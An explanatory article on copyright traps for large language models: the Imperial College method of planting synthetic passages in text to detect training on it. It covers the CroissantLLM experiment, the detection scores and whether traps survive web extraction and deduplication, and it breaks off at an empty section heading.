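# Copyright traps for large language models: the Imperial College method for detecting training on marked text

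## What a copyright trap is and how it is detected

A copyright trap for a large language model is a unique, machine-written passage that a document's owner plants in it, usually many times, before publishing it. Large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. If a developer trains one on the document, the model should then predict the planted passage somewhat better than it otherwise would, and the owner can measure the difference. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024. Matthieu Meeus, Igor Shilov and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye were at Imperial College London. The fourth author, Manuel Faysse of CentraleSupélec in France, belonged to the team building CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion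 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the group had a real training run to plant traps in.

The method is for authors and publishers who suspect that a developer has used their work but have no way to check. Developers used to be more open about their training data. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and colleagues, 2023) notes that Meta described the data for its first LLaMA model but not for LLaMA-2, and that OpenAI released nothing about the data for GPT-4. Lawsuits were part of the reason developers became less open. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases went to a single Manhattan court in April 2025, and that in November 2026 the judge had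 still not decided whether such training is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without a licence.

Litigation has not made developers more forthcoming. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data was among the topics on which companies disclose least. The two averages are not fully comparable because the 2025 edition rewrote the indicators and added companies, but most companies in both editions lost points. Developers must now publish summaries of their training data, but the largest are sidestepping this requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Evidence of what a model was trained on therefore has to come from the model itself.

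### Fake towns and fake words

Copyright traps take their name from an old publishing trick. In *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained on copyrighted material*, Brogan and Ralton quote de Montjoye crediting the trick to early twentieth-century mapmakers, who put phantom towns on their maps to catch copyists. The best-known is Agloe, a fictitious hamlet in New York State that the mapmaker Otto Lindberg and his assistant Ernest Alpers named by scrambling their initials. Finding Agloe on a rival's map would have suggested that the rival had copied theirs.

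Reference books also contained fake entries as traps. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* has an entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a fountain designer turned photographer who never existed. One of its editors, Richard Steins, told *The New Yorker* in 2005, "If someone copied Lillian, then we'd know they'd stolen from us" (quoted in Languagehat's *Esquivalience or releasing giant turtles*). The second edition of the *New Oxford American Dictionary* included the invented word "esquivalience". A good trap is hard to find even for someone who knows it is there. *Dictionaries and the idea of "real words"* (Curzan, 2014) recounts how the writer Henry Alford, knowing only that the fake word began with an e, had to sift through 3,128 entries and consult six lexicographers.

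Agloe eventually stopped working as a trap because a local business took the name and the place became more or less real. A rival mapmaker could then have learned the name without copying. A trap is good evidence only while copying is the only way to get it, so the version for language models uses passages that nobody else has any reason to write.

Meeus and colleagues write that a fake street in a rival's atlas makes the breach self-evident, but that this stops being true once machine learning has aggregated the data. Training reduces a huge body of text to one set of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers how much a planted sentence shifted them. The model may also never write the sentence out, whatever a user types. The owner of a trapped document therefore has to look for a statistical trace.

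### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. CroissantLLM has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the start of a passage, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To test how well the model predicts an existing passage, one looks only at the probability it assigns to the actual next token at each position.

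The loss condenses these probabilities into one number. For a passage $X$ of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities:

$$\text{Loss}(X) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the five tokens of an invented passage the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.92, and the average of these, 1.38, is the loss. The less probable a token is, the more it adds to the loss, and a token that the model was certain of would add nothing. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss over the whole training set, so each passage in the set, including a planted one, shifts the parameters slightly towards values that lower its own loss.

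Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 3.98 (before rounding the loss). This means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick each token from four equally likely candidates. Perplexity and loss always rank passages in the same order. Both depend on the model as well as the passage, so a text can have high perplexity for one model and low perplexity for another, and a copyright trap relies on that difference.

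Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A text from the training data is called a member, and a comparable text from outside it is a non-member. Meeus, Jain and colleagues trace the idea to genetics, where Homer and colleagues asked whether one could tell if a particular person's DNA was in a mixture of many people's. Privacy researchers then applied it to machine learning and found that models tend to make more confident predictions on data from their training set than on other data. Because of this background in privacy research, the traps paper calls the copyright owner "the attacker" and each detection method an "attack".

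Earlier detection methods rely on the model happening to memorise enough of a book's original text, and they did little better than guessing on CroissantLLM. To set a copyright trap, the owner adds something to the book that is easier to detect.

### Making and planting a trap

The owner begins with a reference model, a public model separate from any that may later be suspected. Meeus and colleagues used LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. They gave it an empty prompt and had it generate text by top-k sampling with k = 50. At each step, this method picks the next token at random from the 50 most probable, favouring the likelier ones.

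A setting called temperature, which the researchers varied from 0.5 to 8, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier candidates. A temperature of $t$ raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two candidates at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 8 makes them about 0.54 and 0.46, close to a coin toss. Low temperatures therefore produce smooth, predictable prose, and high ones produce near-gibberish. According to computationalprivacy's *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), the notes to the group's published code, the researchers wanted both kinds of text, and ordinary settings would rarely have produced either.

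From this output they kept passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens whose perplexity under the reference model was between 1 and 101. They sorted these into ten bands (1 to 11, 11 to 21 and so on), collected 50 passages for each band, and discarded the rest. The code also rejects a passage that shares too many tokens with one already chosen, since training on one trap might otherwise help the model predict another. It can also convert each passage to text and back to tokens to check that its length stays the same, because the owner publishes the trap as text.

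Two of the 100-token examples in the paper's appendix illustrate the range. One from the lowest band is an ordinary diary entry that begins "A few days ago, I started a new exercise routine". One from the highest band begins "Founded over seventieth FAR FAR and then over the year".

The researchers controlled for perplexity because they suspected that it affects memorisation. Surprising text should cause larger corrections to the parameters during training, and so be memorised more strongly. Training can also improve a model's predictions more on surprising text. Any decent model predicts the exercise diary well without having trained on it, so training can improve that prediction only a little, whereas it can do much more for the line about "FAR FAR".

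To plant a trap, the researchers inserted copies of it at randomly chosen spaces in a book, so that no word was cut in half. Each trapped book received its own trap, in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 copies. In some books they repeated an excerpt from the book itself instead of a synthetic passage, to test whether text that fits its surroundings behaves differently. Inserting 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap adds 100,000 tokens, which roughly doubles the length of the average book in the collection, originally about 98,000 tokens.

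Brogan and Ralton describe a gentler arrangement in which a publisher spreads copies of one trap across a whole collection, such as all of the BBC's travel articles, and hides them from readers. That seems a much more natural use of the method. But a positive result would then be evidence of training on the collection, not on any particular article in it. The ICML experiment did not test this arrangement because it kept each trap within a single book.

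After that, the owner publishes the document. To test a suspect model, which the paper calls the target model, the owner submits the trap to it and reads the probability it assigns to each token. This requires only black-box access, which means the owner can query the model and see its token probabilities but cannot see its weights (parameters). The owner also doesn't need the training data, or any knowledge of the target when writing the trap, so a single trap can in principle test models that did not exist when the owner planted it.

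The method still requires token probabilities, which not every commercial service supplies. In their earlier work, Meeus, Jain and colleagues also assumed that the model had not yet gone through the instruction tuning and human feedback that turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot, because those steps can shift the probabilities. The traps paper likewise targets a model straight out of pretraining.

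The owner wants to know whether a model trained on the document, but the test only checks whether it trained on the trap. Because the trap appears only in that document, a sign that the model trained on the trap is also a sign that it trained on the document. "Copyright Traps for Large Language Models" treats the result as a lower bound on what an owner could detect, since the text around the trap may also hold evidence.

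### Three scores

Meeus and colleagues took three existing ways of turning token probabilities into a score. The simplest, which they credit to Yeom and colleagues, is the target model's loss on the trap:

$$\alpha_{\text{loss}} = \text{Loss}_{\text{target}}(X)$$

A lower value suggests a member. If the target gives our five tokens the probabilities above, the score is 1.38.

Min-K% Prob comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Their hypothesis is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few outlier words to which the model gives very low probability, and that a text from the training data is less likely to contain any. The score therefore disregards most of the passage and averages the log-probabilities of its least probable k% of tokens:

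$$\alpha_{\text{Min-K}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t_i \in \text{Min-K\%}(X)}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $E$ is the number of tokens that remain. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and found that 20 worked best, and the traps paper kept that value. Twenty per cent of five tokens is one token, here the one with probability 0.1, so the example scores log 0.1, or −2.30. For a 100-token trap, the score would be an average over twenty tokens. The formula has no minus sign in front, so the direction is reversed, and a higher score, closer to zero, suggests a member.

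For the Ratio score, which goes back to work by Carlini and colleagues, the owner also computes the reference model's loss on the same passage and divides by it:

$$\alpha_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{Loss}_{\text{target}}(X)}{\text{Loss}_{\text{reference}}(X)}$$

If the reference loss in the example is 1.75, the Ratio score is 1.38 / 1.75 = 0.79. As with the plain loss, a lower score suggests that the sequence was in the training data.

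Dividing by the reference loss helps because plain loss depends both on how hard a passage is for any model and on whether this particular model trained on it. This is especially a problem with traps, which were deliberately chosen to have perplexities from 1 to 101, so their reference losses range from 0 to about 4.6. If training on a trap lowers its loss by, say, 0.2, that effect is lost in so wide a range. Suppose a second invented passage is bland, was not in the training data, and has a loss of 1.20 on both models. Its plain loss is lower than the five-token passage's 1.38, so it wrongly looks more likely to be a member. Its Ratio is higher, at 1.00 against 0.79, so the five-token passage correctly ranks as the likelier member.

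The ideal comparison would be the target model retrained from scratch without the trap. That would cost too much, so the method uses a reference model instead. Shi and colleagues had decided against reference models for this kind of problem. The usual kind must be trained on data from the same distribution as the target's, which developers do not release, and the training would cost far too much. An existing public model is a cruder substitute, but LLaMA-2 cannot have trained on these traps, because it had already been trained when it generated them.

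The two models differ in size, training data and how they split text into tokens, so a Ratio of exactly 1 is not a neutral baseline. A target much weaker than the reference could well score above 1 on every passage, including the traps. A score of 0.79 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of passages that the owner knows were not in the target's training data.

The Imperial College group made its held-back traps by running the same generator again with a different random seed and keeping the output out of the training data. This is probably the most valuable part of the design, because the planted and held-back traps do not differ in origin. The group's 2023 detector had compared books that were available for training with books that appeared online only after the model's release, and it had seemed to work very well. Meeus, Jain and colleagues later added a footnote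 to that paper, warning that the detector might have picked up differences between the two sets of books instead of memorisation.

"Copyright Traps for Large Language Models" evaluates a score by applying it to equal numbers of members and non-members and computing its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of members that a test catches against the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three planted traps have Ratio scores of 0.79, 0.90 and 1.05, and three held-back ones have 0.95, 1.00 and 1.10. The planted trap has the lower, more member-like score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score would give 1.

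An AUC measures how well a score performs across a population of traps. It does not set a threshold, and an owner with one trapped book cannot determine from it how confident to be about that book.

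## The CroissantLLM experiment and how many repetitions a trap needs

Few academic groups can afford to train a realistic language model just to test traps, so Meeus and colleagues used a training run that Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues had already planned. *CroissantLLM* (Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes the run, which took 17 days on 240 graphics processors of Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French government. The model has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code, or more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. This is far more than usual for a model of this size, because the team wanted it to be cheap to run and as good as possible for its size. Meeus and colleagues expected the model to memorise little because it had so few parameters relative to its training text, which made it a hard test for traps.

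The researchers planted the traps in books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. They collected 9,542 books that did not appear elsewhere in the training data, each at least 5,000 tokens long. They kept 500 out of training, included another 500 unaltered, and planted one trap in each of 7,500 others. Of these, 6,000 received synthetic traps, with 50 books for each combination of the three lengths, four repetition counts and ten perplexity bands. The other 1,500 each received 100 copies of an excerpt from the book itself.

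Training went through the trapped books twice, so a trap with 1,000 copies in its book appeared about 2,000 times. Faysse and colleagues put the planted material at 555 million tokens, and two passes over it made up just under 0.04 per cent of the whole run. For each trap length and number of repetitions, the researchers compared 500 planted traps, 50 from each perplexity band, with 500 they had not planted.

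Random planting is the main strength of this design. Earlier studies of memorisation mostly took passages that were repeated in the training data and checked whether models had memorised the more frequent ones better. But frequent passages also differ from rare ones in other ways. A passage with thousands of copies might be a publisher's standard footer, while one with a handful might come from a novel that is in the collection several times. If a model predicts the footer better, the cause could be the repetition or the formulaic wording of footers. In the CroissantLLM experiment, the researchers randomly chose which trap went into which book and how many times. Apart from luck in the draw, only the planting can explain why the model predicts planted traps better than held-back ones.

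The group later checked that the planted and held-back traps were alike. In *SoK*, a survey of membership inference on language models, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by word counts, without using CroissantLLM. Its AUC was 0.543 with a standard deviation of 0.037, so it did about as well as guessing.

### Existing methods on books without traps

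Before testing any traps, Meeus and colleagues tried two existing methods on the 500 unaltered books that were in the training data and the 500 that were not. One was the group's own 2023 detector, which collects token probabilities across a whole book and trains a classifier on them. The other, from Shi and colleagues, takes 100 random excerpts of 512 tokens from each book, classifies each excerpt by its Min-K% Prob score and averages the results. The first had an AUC of 0.513 and the second 0.524. They had scored 0.86 and 0.88 in their original settings, on other models and books.

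Meeus and colleagues concluded that CroissantLLM memorises much less than the models in the earlier work. They compared it with LLaMA 7B, which has more than five times as many parameters and was trained on a similar amount of data. Weaker memorisation is plausible, but it is probably not the main reason CroissantLLM's scores were lower, because the earlier scores were almost certainly inflated.

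In the *SoK* survey, Meeus and colleagues ran their word-counting classifier on the test sets behind those two scores. It reached 0.94 on the books that Shi and colleagues had used. One clue was that contractions such as "didn't" were more common in one group of books than in the other. The classifier reached 0.89 on the team's own 2023 books, even after the researchers had cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove Project Gutenberg's standard notices, whose wording had changed over the years. A detector could therefore have scored 0.86 or 0.88 on these books without detecting any memorisation.

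The survey also tried both methods on Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had set aside a random part of the data before training. On scientific papers from that data, neither method exceeded 0.55. So CroissantLLM's size alone can't explain why the methods failed on it, and owners may need something like traps for larger models too.

### Length and repetitions

The table gives the AUC of the Ratio score, which divides the target model's loss by the reference model's, for the synthetic traps.

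| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

With 500 traps on each side, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.02, so the AUC of 0.521 for 50-token traps repeated 100 times is indistinguishable from guessing. Meeus and colleagues present this as contrary to popular intuition, because earlier research had given the impression that a model readily memorises whatever it trains on a hundred times. Traps of 100 tokens, also repeated 100 times, scored 0.639. The best result, 0.748, came from 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times.

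The score of 0.550 for 100-token traps planted once is weak evidence that they worked. Measured by plain loss, the same traps scored 0.482, and 25-token traps planted once scored 0.454, which is worse than guessing and cannot be an effect of training on them. In the published code, Meeus and colleagues use a single set of held-back traps for each length, so an unrepresentative set would shift a whole row of the table up or down. Comparing figures within a row is safer. For 100-token traps, the rise from 0.550 to 0.748 is about ten times the usual chance variation.

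The Ratio score was clearly the best of the three on these traps. For 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, plain loss scored 0.611 and Min-K% Prob 0.599. Ratio may have benefited because its reference model, LLaMA-2 7B, also generated the traps. The advantage is fair, since an owner can also use the same model for both.

The best result required 100,000 tokens of trap copies, which roughly double the length of an average book. In a book of the minimum length, 5,000 tokens, trap copies would make up about 95 per cent of the finished text.

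Lengthening a trap seems to improve detection with less added text than making more copies. A 100-token trap in 100 copies adds 10,000 tokens and scored 0.639, while a 50-token trap in 1,000 copies adds 50,000 tokens and scored 0.627. The researchers did not try traps of more than 100 tokens, so it is unclear whether longer traps would work better still.

Putting all the copies in one book may also have made some of them less effective. CroissantLLM trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens at a time. In an average book with 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, each stretch would contain about ten copies. Language models are good at continuing a passage that occurred earlier in the same stretch, so after the first copy or two the model could have predicted the later ones by copying, and they would have changed its parameters less. If so, a publisher who spread 1,000 copies over 1,000 articles might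 get a stronger effect than the table suggests.

### What else affects detection

Meeus and colleagues wondered whether the shorter traps failed because they were unrelated to the books around them. Models cope well with noisy training text, so training might in effect have ignored a passage about carpet squares in the middle of a novel. The researchers tested this idea with the excerpts from the books themselves. Excerpts of 50 tokens, repeated 100 times, had an AUC of 0.492, and the researchers concluded that the idea was wrong.

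That conclusion is too strong. Synthetic traps of the same length and number of copies were also undetectable, so the comparison can't show whether fitting in with the book would help a trap that works. Excerpts of 100 tokens would have been more informative, since synthetic traps of that length reached 0.639 with 100 copies, but the paper reports results only for 50-token excerpts.

Traps with higher perplexity were generally easier to detect. For 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 in the most predictable bands to about 0.8 in the least predictable ones. The correlation between perplexity and AUC across the ten bands was 0.715, with a p-value of 0.02, so a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Each band has only 50 planted traps, so its individual figure is rough, but the trend fits the reasoning behind the design, which is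 that surprising text causes larger corrections during training. This is slightly awkward for an owner, because the most detectable traps have much higher perplexity than anything in an ordinary book.

The authors also examined passages that occur many times in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found that the most repeated ones tend to have low perplexity. They then mistakenly write that such passages are easier to memorise, the opposite of what their experiment found. Based on the measured result, these passages should be harder to detect for a given number of copies, so studies that rely on natural repetition would tend to understate how much repetition matters. The authors' broader point, that perplexity can distort such studies, still holds.

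Faysse's team saved the model every 5,000 training steps, about 38 times in all, which let the researchers track the traps throughout training. For traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC climbed steadily and was still rising when training ended. Because the data had been shuffled, exposures to each trap built up at an even rate, and the steady rise is what one would expect if every additional exposure helps detection. Longer training on the same data would probably have made the traps easier to detect.

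An owner also knows which text comes just before each copy of the trap, and can supply it when testing the model. Meeus and colleagues tried this with the preceding 100 tokens of the book. For 50-token traps, this raised the AUC from 0.627 to 0.685 with 1,000 copies, and from 0.521 to 0.581 with 100 copies. For 25-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from 0.557 to 0.603. The added text did not help with the longest traps, and the best score fell from 0.748 to 0.739. An AUC of 0.581 is weak but well above chance, so the finding that 50-token traps are undetectable with 100 copies applies only when the trap is tested without the preceding text.

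The last test was whether storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, which developers often do to save memory, erases the faint traces that a trap leaves. The best AUC barely changed, from 0.748 at the full 32 bits to 0.745 at 16 bits and 0.738 at 8 bits. It fell noticeably only at 4 bits, to 0.697, which is still far above chance.

### Later use of the traps

Meeus and colleagues have since published the traps, and Faysse and colleagues released the model along with its saved copies. This gives other researchers a rare chance to study a real language model with a known, randomly chosen set of passages in its training data.

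The group itself has made the most substantial use of the released traps so far. For the *SoK* survey, Meeus and colleagues ran 14 detection methods on them, several of them newer than the traps paper. The Ratio score again came first at 1,000 copies, with an AUC of 0.704, followed by Min-K% Prob at 0.626. Ratio scored 0.617 with 100 copies and 0.542 with 10. These figures are a little lower than the original ones, perhaps because different traps were held back, so the best result is probably better given as 0.70 to 0.75 than as exactly 0.748. None of the newer methods beat Ratio at 1,000 copies, although their inventors had reported improvements on older methods, mostly using test sets with the same flaw as the 2023 books.

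The survey recommends the traps and text from The Pile as the two standard tests for methods that work on short passages. It also warns that methods that succeed on traps may not work on ordinary writing, because traps are unusually distinctive and some were repeated many times.

### One small model

These results come from a single training run of one small model, with traps only in books. The chance variation of 0.02 accounts for which traps were drawn, but not for how results might differ in a second training run. Traps might also work differently in news articles or web pages than in long, old books.

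The later *Hubble* experiment (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how the numbers would change for other models. The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens. They planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions at random, up to 256 times each, with no more than one in any training sequence. Most were ordinary texts rather than traps, but the method was otherwise similar.

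Memorisation depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set, so the same number of copies had less effect in the larger set. The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. When it trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to produce a statistically significant difference in loss. When the researchers planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end. CroissantLLM avoided this problem because the copies of its traps were spread over the whole run.

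A thousand copies is therefore not a fixed requirement. CroissantLLM was trained on six times as much text as the largest Hubble models, which may be part of why its traps needed so many copies. Commercial models are trained on even more text, which would dilute a trap further. Wei and colleagues give a total of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, five times CroissantLLM's. But the largest commercial models also have many times more parameters, which should make a trap easier to detect. The Hubble models are too small to show which effect would be larger.

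## Whether traps survive web scraping and data cleaning

The researchers put traps directly into CroissantLLM's training data, so the model trained on them. A publisher can only put traps on web pages and hope that a crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) collects them. Developers then clean the text heavily before training on it.

If data cleaning removes a trap but keeps the text around it, the owner's test will find nothing even though the developer trained on the article. This problem does not arise when a filter discards the whole article, because then there is no training on it to detect.

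### From web page to plain text

Meeus and colleagues concede that the method may not be practical for book authors. Few novelists would accept 1,000 copies of a nonsensical passage in a book. The method suits online publishers better because a web page can contain text that browsers do not display. *ExpShield* (2024), a proposal for protecting web text from unauthorised use, demonstrates several ways to hide text. The simplest is the style setting "display: none", which makes the browser leave an element out of the displayed page. Another is to place the text far off the edge of the screen at a font size of zero. Online publishers can also spread the copies over many articles.

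Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible HTML element and ran the Apache Nutch crawler on the page, which collected the trap. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive is a major source of training data, uses the same crawler.

A hidden trap probably survives the crawl, because a crawler downloads all of a page's code, including hidden elements. Developers then use another program to extract plain text from the code. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared extractors on about 900,000 pages. Two of them, Resiliparse and trafilatura, produced text at most half as long as the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Much of what they cut was menus, standard notices and copyright statements, but they could easily cut a trap too.

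According to its documentation, Resiliparse extracts the visible text of a page and skips scripts, style sheets and a few other elements that are generally invisible. This suggests it could remove hidden traps, although the outcome may depend on how the publisher hides them. An extractor that ignores style settings can't distinguish a hidden paragraph from a visible one.

Even visible additions do not always survive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated planting short question-and-answer pairs in the comment sections of web pages, and Resiliparse kept 72 per cent of them. A trap in the body of an article might be more likely to survive than a comment, but hiding it could cancel that advantage. Invisible characters, which some other marking methods use, seem more likely to survive. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models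 with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reproduced common cleaning pipelines, and nearly all such characters remained. But those characters sit within the visible text, so this result is weak evidence about whether a hidden paragraph would survive.

The same trap may also reach one developer and not another, depending on which extractor each uses. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), a comparison of extractors, shows a programming tutorial from which jusText removed the code examples while Resiliparse kept them. Newer tools may remove more traps. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a language model that reads the full rendered page and selects the lines worth keeping. On one page, it kept the news article, while two competing tools kept a list of unrelated headlines. A model that does this well could well discard a trap too, since the trap is unrelated to the article. Before relying on hidden traps,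 publishers can at least run the free extractors on their own pages to see whether the traps survive.

### Deduplication

Developers next remove duplicates, which waste computing time and tend to make models worse. Most pipelines deduplicate whole documents. They find exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of the text, and near-copies with MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of tokens two documents share. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sets the threshold for a near-copy at 80 per cent of the distinct runs in the two documents combined.

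Two articles that share a trap fall far below this threshold. Suppose the same 100-token trap is added to two unrelated articles of 1,000 tokens each. Each article then has 1,096 runs of five tokens, 96 of them inside the trap. Together the articles have 2,096 distinct runs, of which they share about 4.6 per cent.

Traps are more at risk in short documents, but they survived in a test by Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), reported in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. The researchers put 25 copies of a 100-token passage into documents of about 300 words. The most similar pair of documents had a similarity score of 0.63, below the usual cut-off for removal of 0.8.

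Repeated passages also survive deduplication in large collections. The developers of SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens, removed about half of the original data as duplicate documents. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that more than 700,000 passages still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

Passage-level deduplication is much more likely to remove traps. The standard method uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that begins there. Identical passages end up next to each other, so a program can find and delete any repeated run of at least a chosen length, usually 50 tokens. This would remove traps of 50 or 100 tokens. Traps of 25 tokens would escape, but they were barely detectable in CroissantLLM even with 1,000 copies.

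Meeus and colleagues argued in 2024 that traps would remain useful for the foreseeable future because most developers deduplicated only whole documents. They wrote that deduplicating passages takes a lot of computation on terabytes of text and can make a model worse at some tasks. They also reported that filters based on simple rules or on perplexity did not affect their traps.

The argument about cost has not held up well. The developers of two large datasets, RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400, had already removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. *Olmo 3* reports passage-level deduplication of 9.8 billion web documents, which deleted 14 per cent of the text. But the practice is not universal, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that removes whole documents, which would leave traps in place.

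By January 2026 the Imperial group had changed its view. Shilov and colleagues now write that common deduplication techniques would "trivially" remove traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times. That is true of the standard 50-token method, but Olmo 3's pipeline removes repeated strings of at least 500 bytes. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a 100-token trap is about 400 bytes long and would probably remain. If a publisher put the trap next to the same footer on every page, however, the two would form one longer repeated string and the trap would be removed.

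Olmo 3's pipeline also discards documents that contain a lot of internal repetition, and this step alone removed 12.5 per cent of the original pool. A page filled with copies of one trap would likely be removed too. There would then be no training on that page to detect, but the owner would also get no evidence about anything else the developer took. Placing a single copy in each article avoids the problem.

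### Fuzzy traps

To help traps survive passage-level deduplication, the Imperial group makes the copies slightly different from each other. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) call these copies fuzzy traps in *Mosaic Memory*. They started with a 100-token trap written by LLaMA-2 7B and altered it with RoBERTa, a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides.

For each new copy, the researchers chose R positions at random and replaced the token at each one with a different token from RoBERTa's 50 most likely for that position. They made nine altered copies this way and planted them in a book along with the original.

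They did this for 100 traps in 100 books, then fine-tuned CroissantLLM (trained the finished model a little further) on the books. To test the model, they compared the Ratio scores of the 100 original traps with those of 100 new traps they had held back. The table gives the AUC for different kinds of copies.

| Copies in each book | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 original only | 0.59 |
| 10 exact copies | 0.90 |
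| 10 copies, R = 4 | 0.87 |
| 10 copies, R = 8 | 0.84 |
| 10 copies, R = 32 | 0.68 |

Altered copies with four tokens replaced did almost as well as exact copies. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, they still improved on the result of 0.59 for a single copy, so the model did not treat them as unrelated text.

Four random replacements are not enough to avoid deduplication, because they sometimes fall close together and leave a long stretch unchanged. The longest run shared by any two copies averaged 61 tokens, which a 50-token filter would catch. Shilov and colleagues therefore divided the trap into equal blocks and replaced one token in each. With four blocks of 25 tokens, at most 48 unchanged tokens can separate two neighboring replacements, which happens when one is the first token of its block and the other is the last token of the next. The longest shared run fell to 41 tokens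 on average, while the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.869 to 0.861. With random positions, it took eight replacements to get a similar run length, and the AUC was 0.840.

These AUCs can't be compared with the much lower pretraining results, where ten copies of a 100-token trap scored 0.552. The traps made up more than 1 per cent of the fine-tuning text, a far larger share than in CroissantLLM's original training run, and the model was trained on them at the very end. The absolute scores also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Only the comparison between fuzzy and exact copies is informative, and its result held at every learning rate the researchers tried.

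### What an altered copy is worth

The 2026 paper, published in *Nature Communications*, grew out of this work and measured the effect on four other models: GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers again planted one original and nine altered copies per trap, and then worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC. If that number is $\nu$ and the total number of copies is $n$, each altered copy is worth

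$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{n - 1}$$

exact copies. The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because one copy is always the original. In one run on GPT-Neo, ten copies with 10 per cent of their tokens replaced had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so each altered copy was worth 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60.

Averaged over five runs, copies with 10 per cent of their tokens replaced had between 60 per cent (Gemma) and 65 per cent (GPT-Neo) of the effect of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, they still had 13 to 19 per cent. In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Imperial's announcement of the paper, Ntumba (2026) gives 60 to 80 per cent for copies with 10 per cent modification. The 80 per cent figure comes from including other kinds of edits.

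An owner who varies the copies of a trap to avoid deduplication needs more of them. On GPT-Neo, a copy with 5 per cent of its tokens replaced counted as about 0.78 of an exact copy. If the same rate applied in pretraining, it would take about 1,300 such copies to match 1,000 exact ones, which seems feasible for a publisher with a large archive. But neither paper trained a model from scratch on fuzzy traps, so the rate in pretraining could be different.

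Inserting tokens may be a better way to vary a trap than replacing them. Shilov and colleagues also tried inserting one random token after every 20 tokens of the original. The longest shared run was only 20 tokens, short enough to escape much stricter filters, yet each copy had 0.83 times the effect of an exact copy.

A paraphrase of a trap by any of three language models had only 0.13 to 0.34 of the effect of an exact copy, compared with 0.43 for a copy in which random words had replaced 15 per cent of the tokens. The models trained on the traps mostly memorised particular tokens and their order, and meaning played a small part, so an owner who varies a trap is better off changing a few tokens than rewording it.

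Developers could also delete near-copies, but they would lose a lot of ordinary text. In SlimPajama, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average about 4,000 more that differed by only a few edits. Many come from harmless templated text, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ mainly in the name and a few facts. Searching for near-copies also takes far more computing than searching for exact copies.

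### Deliberate removal

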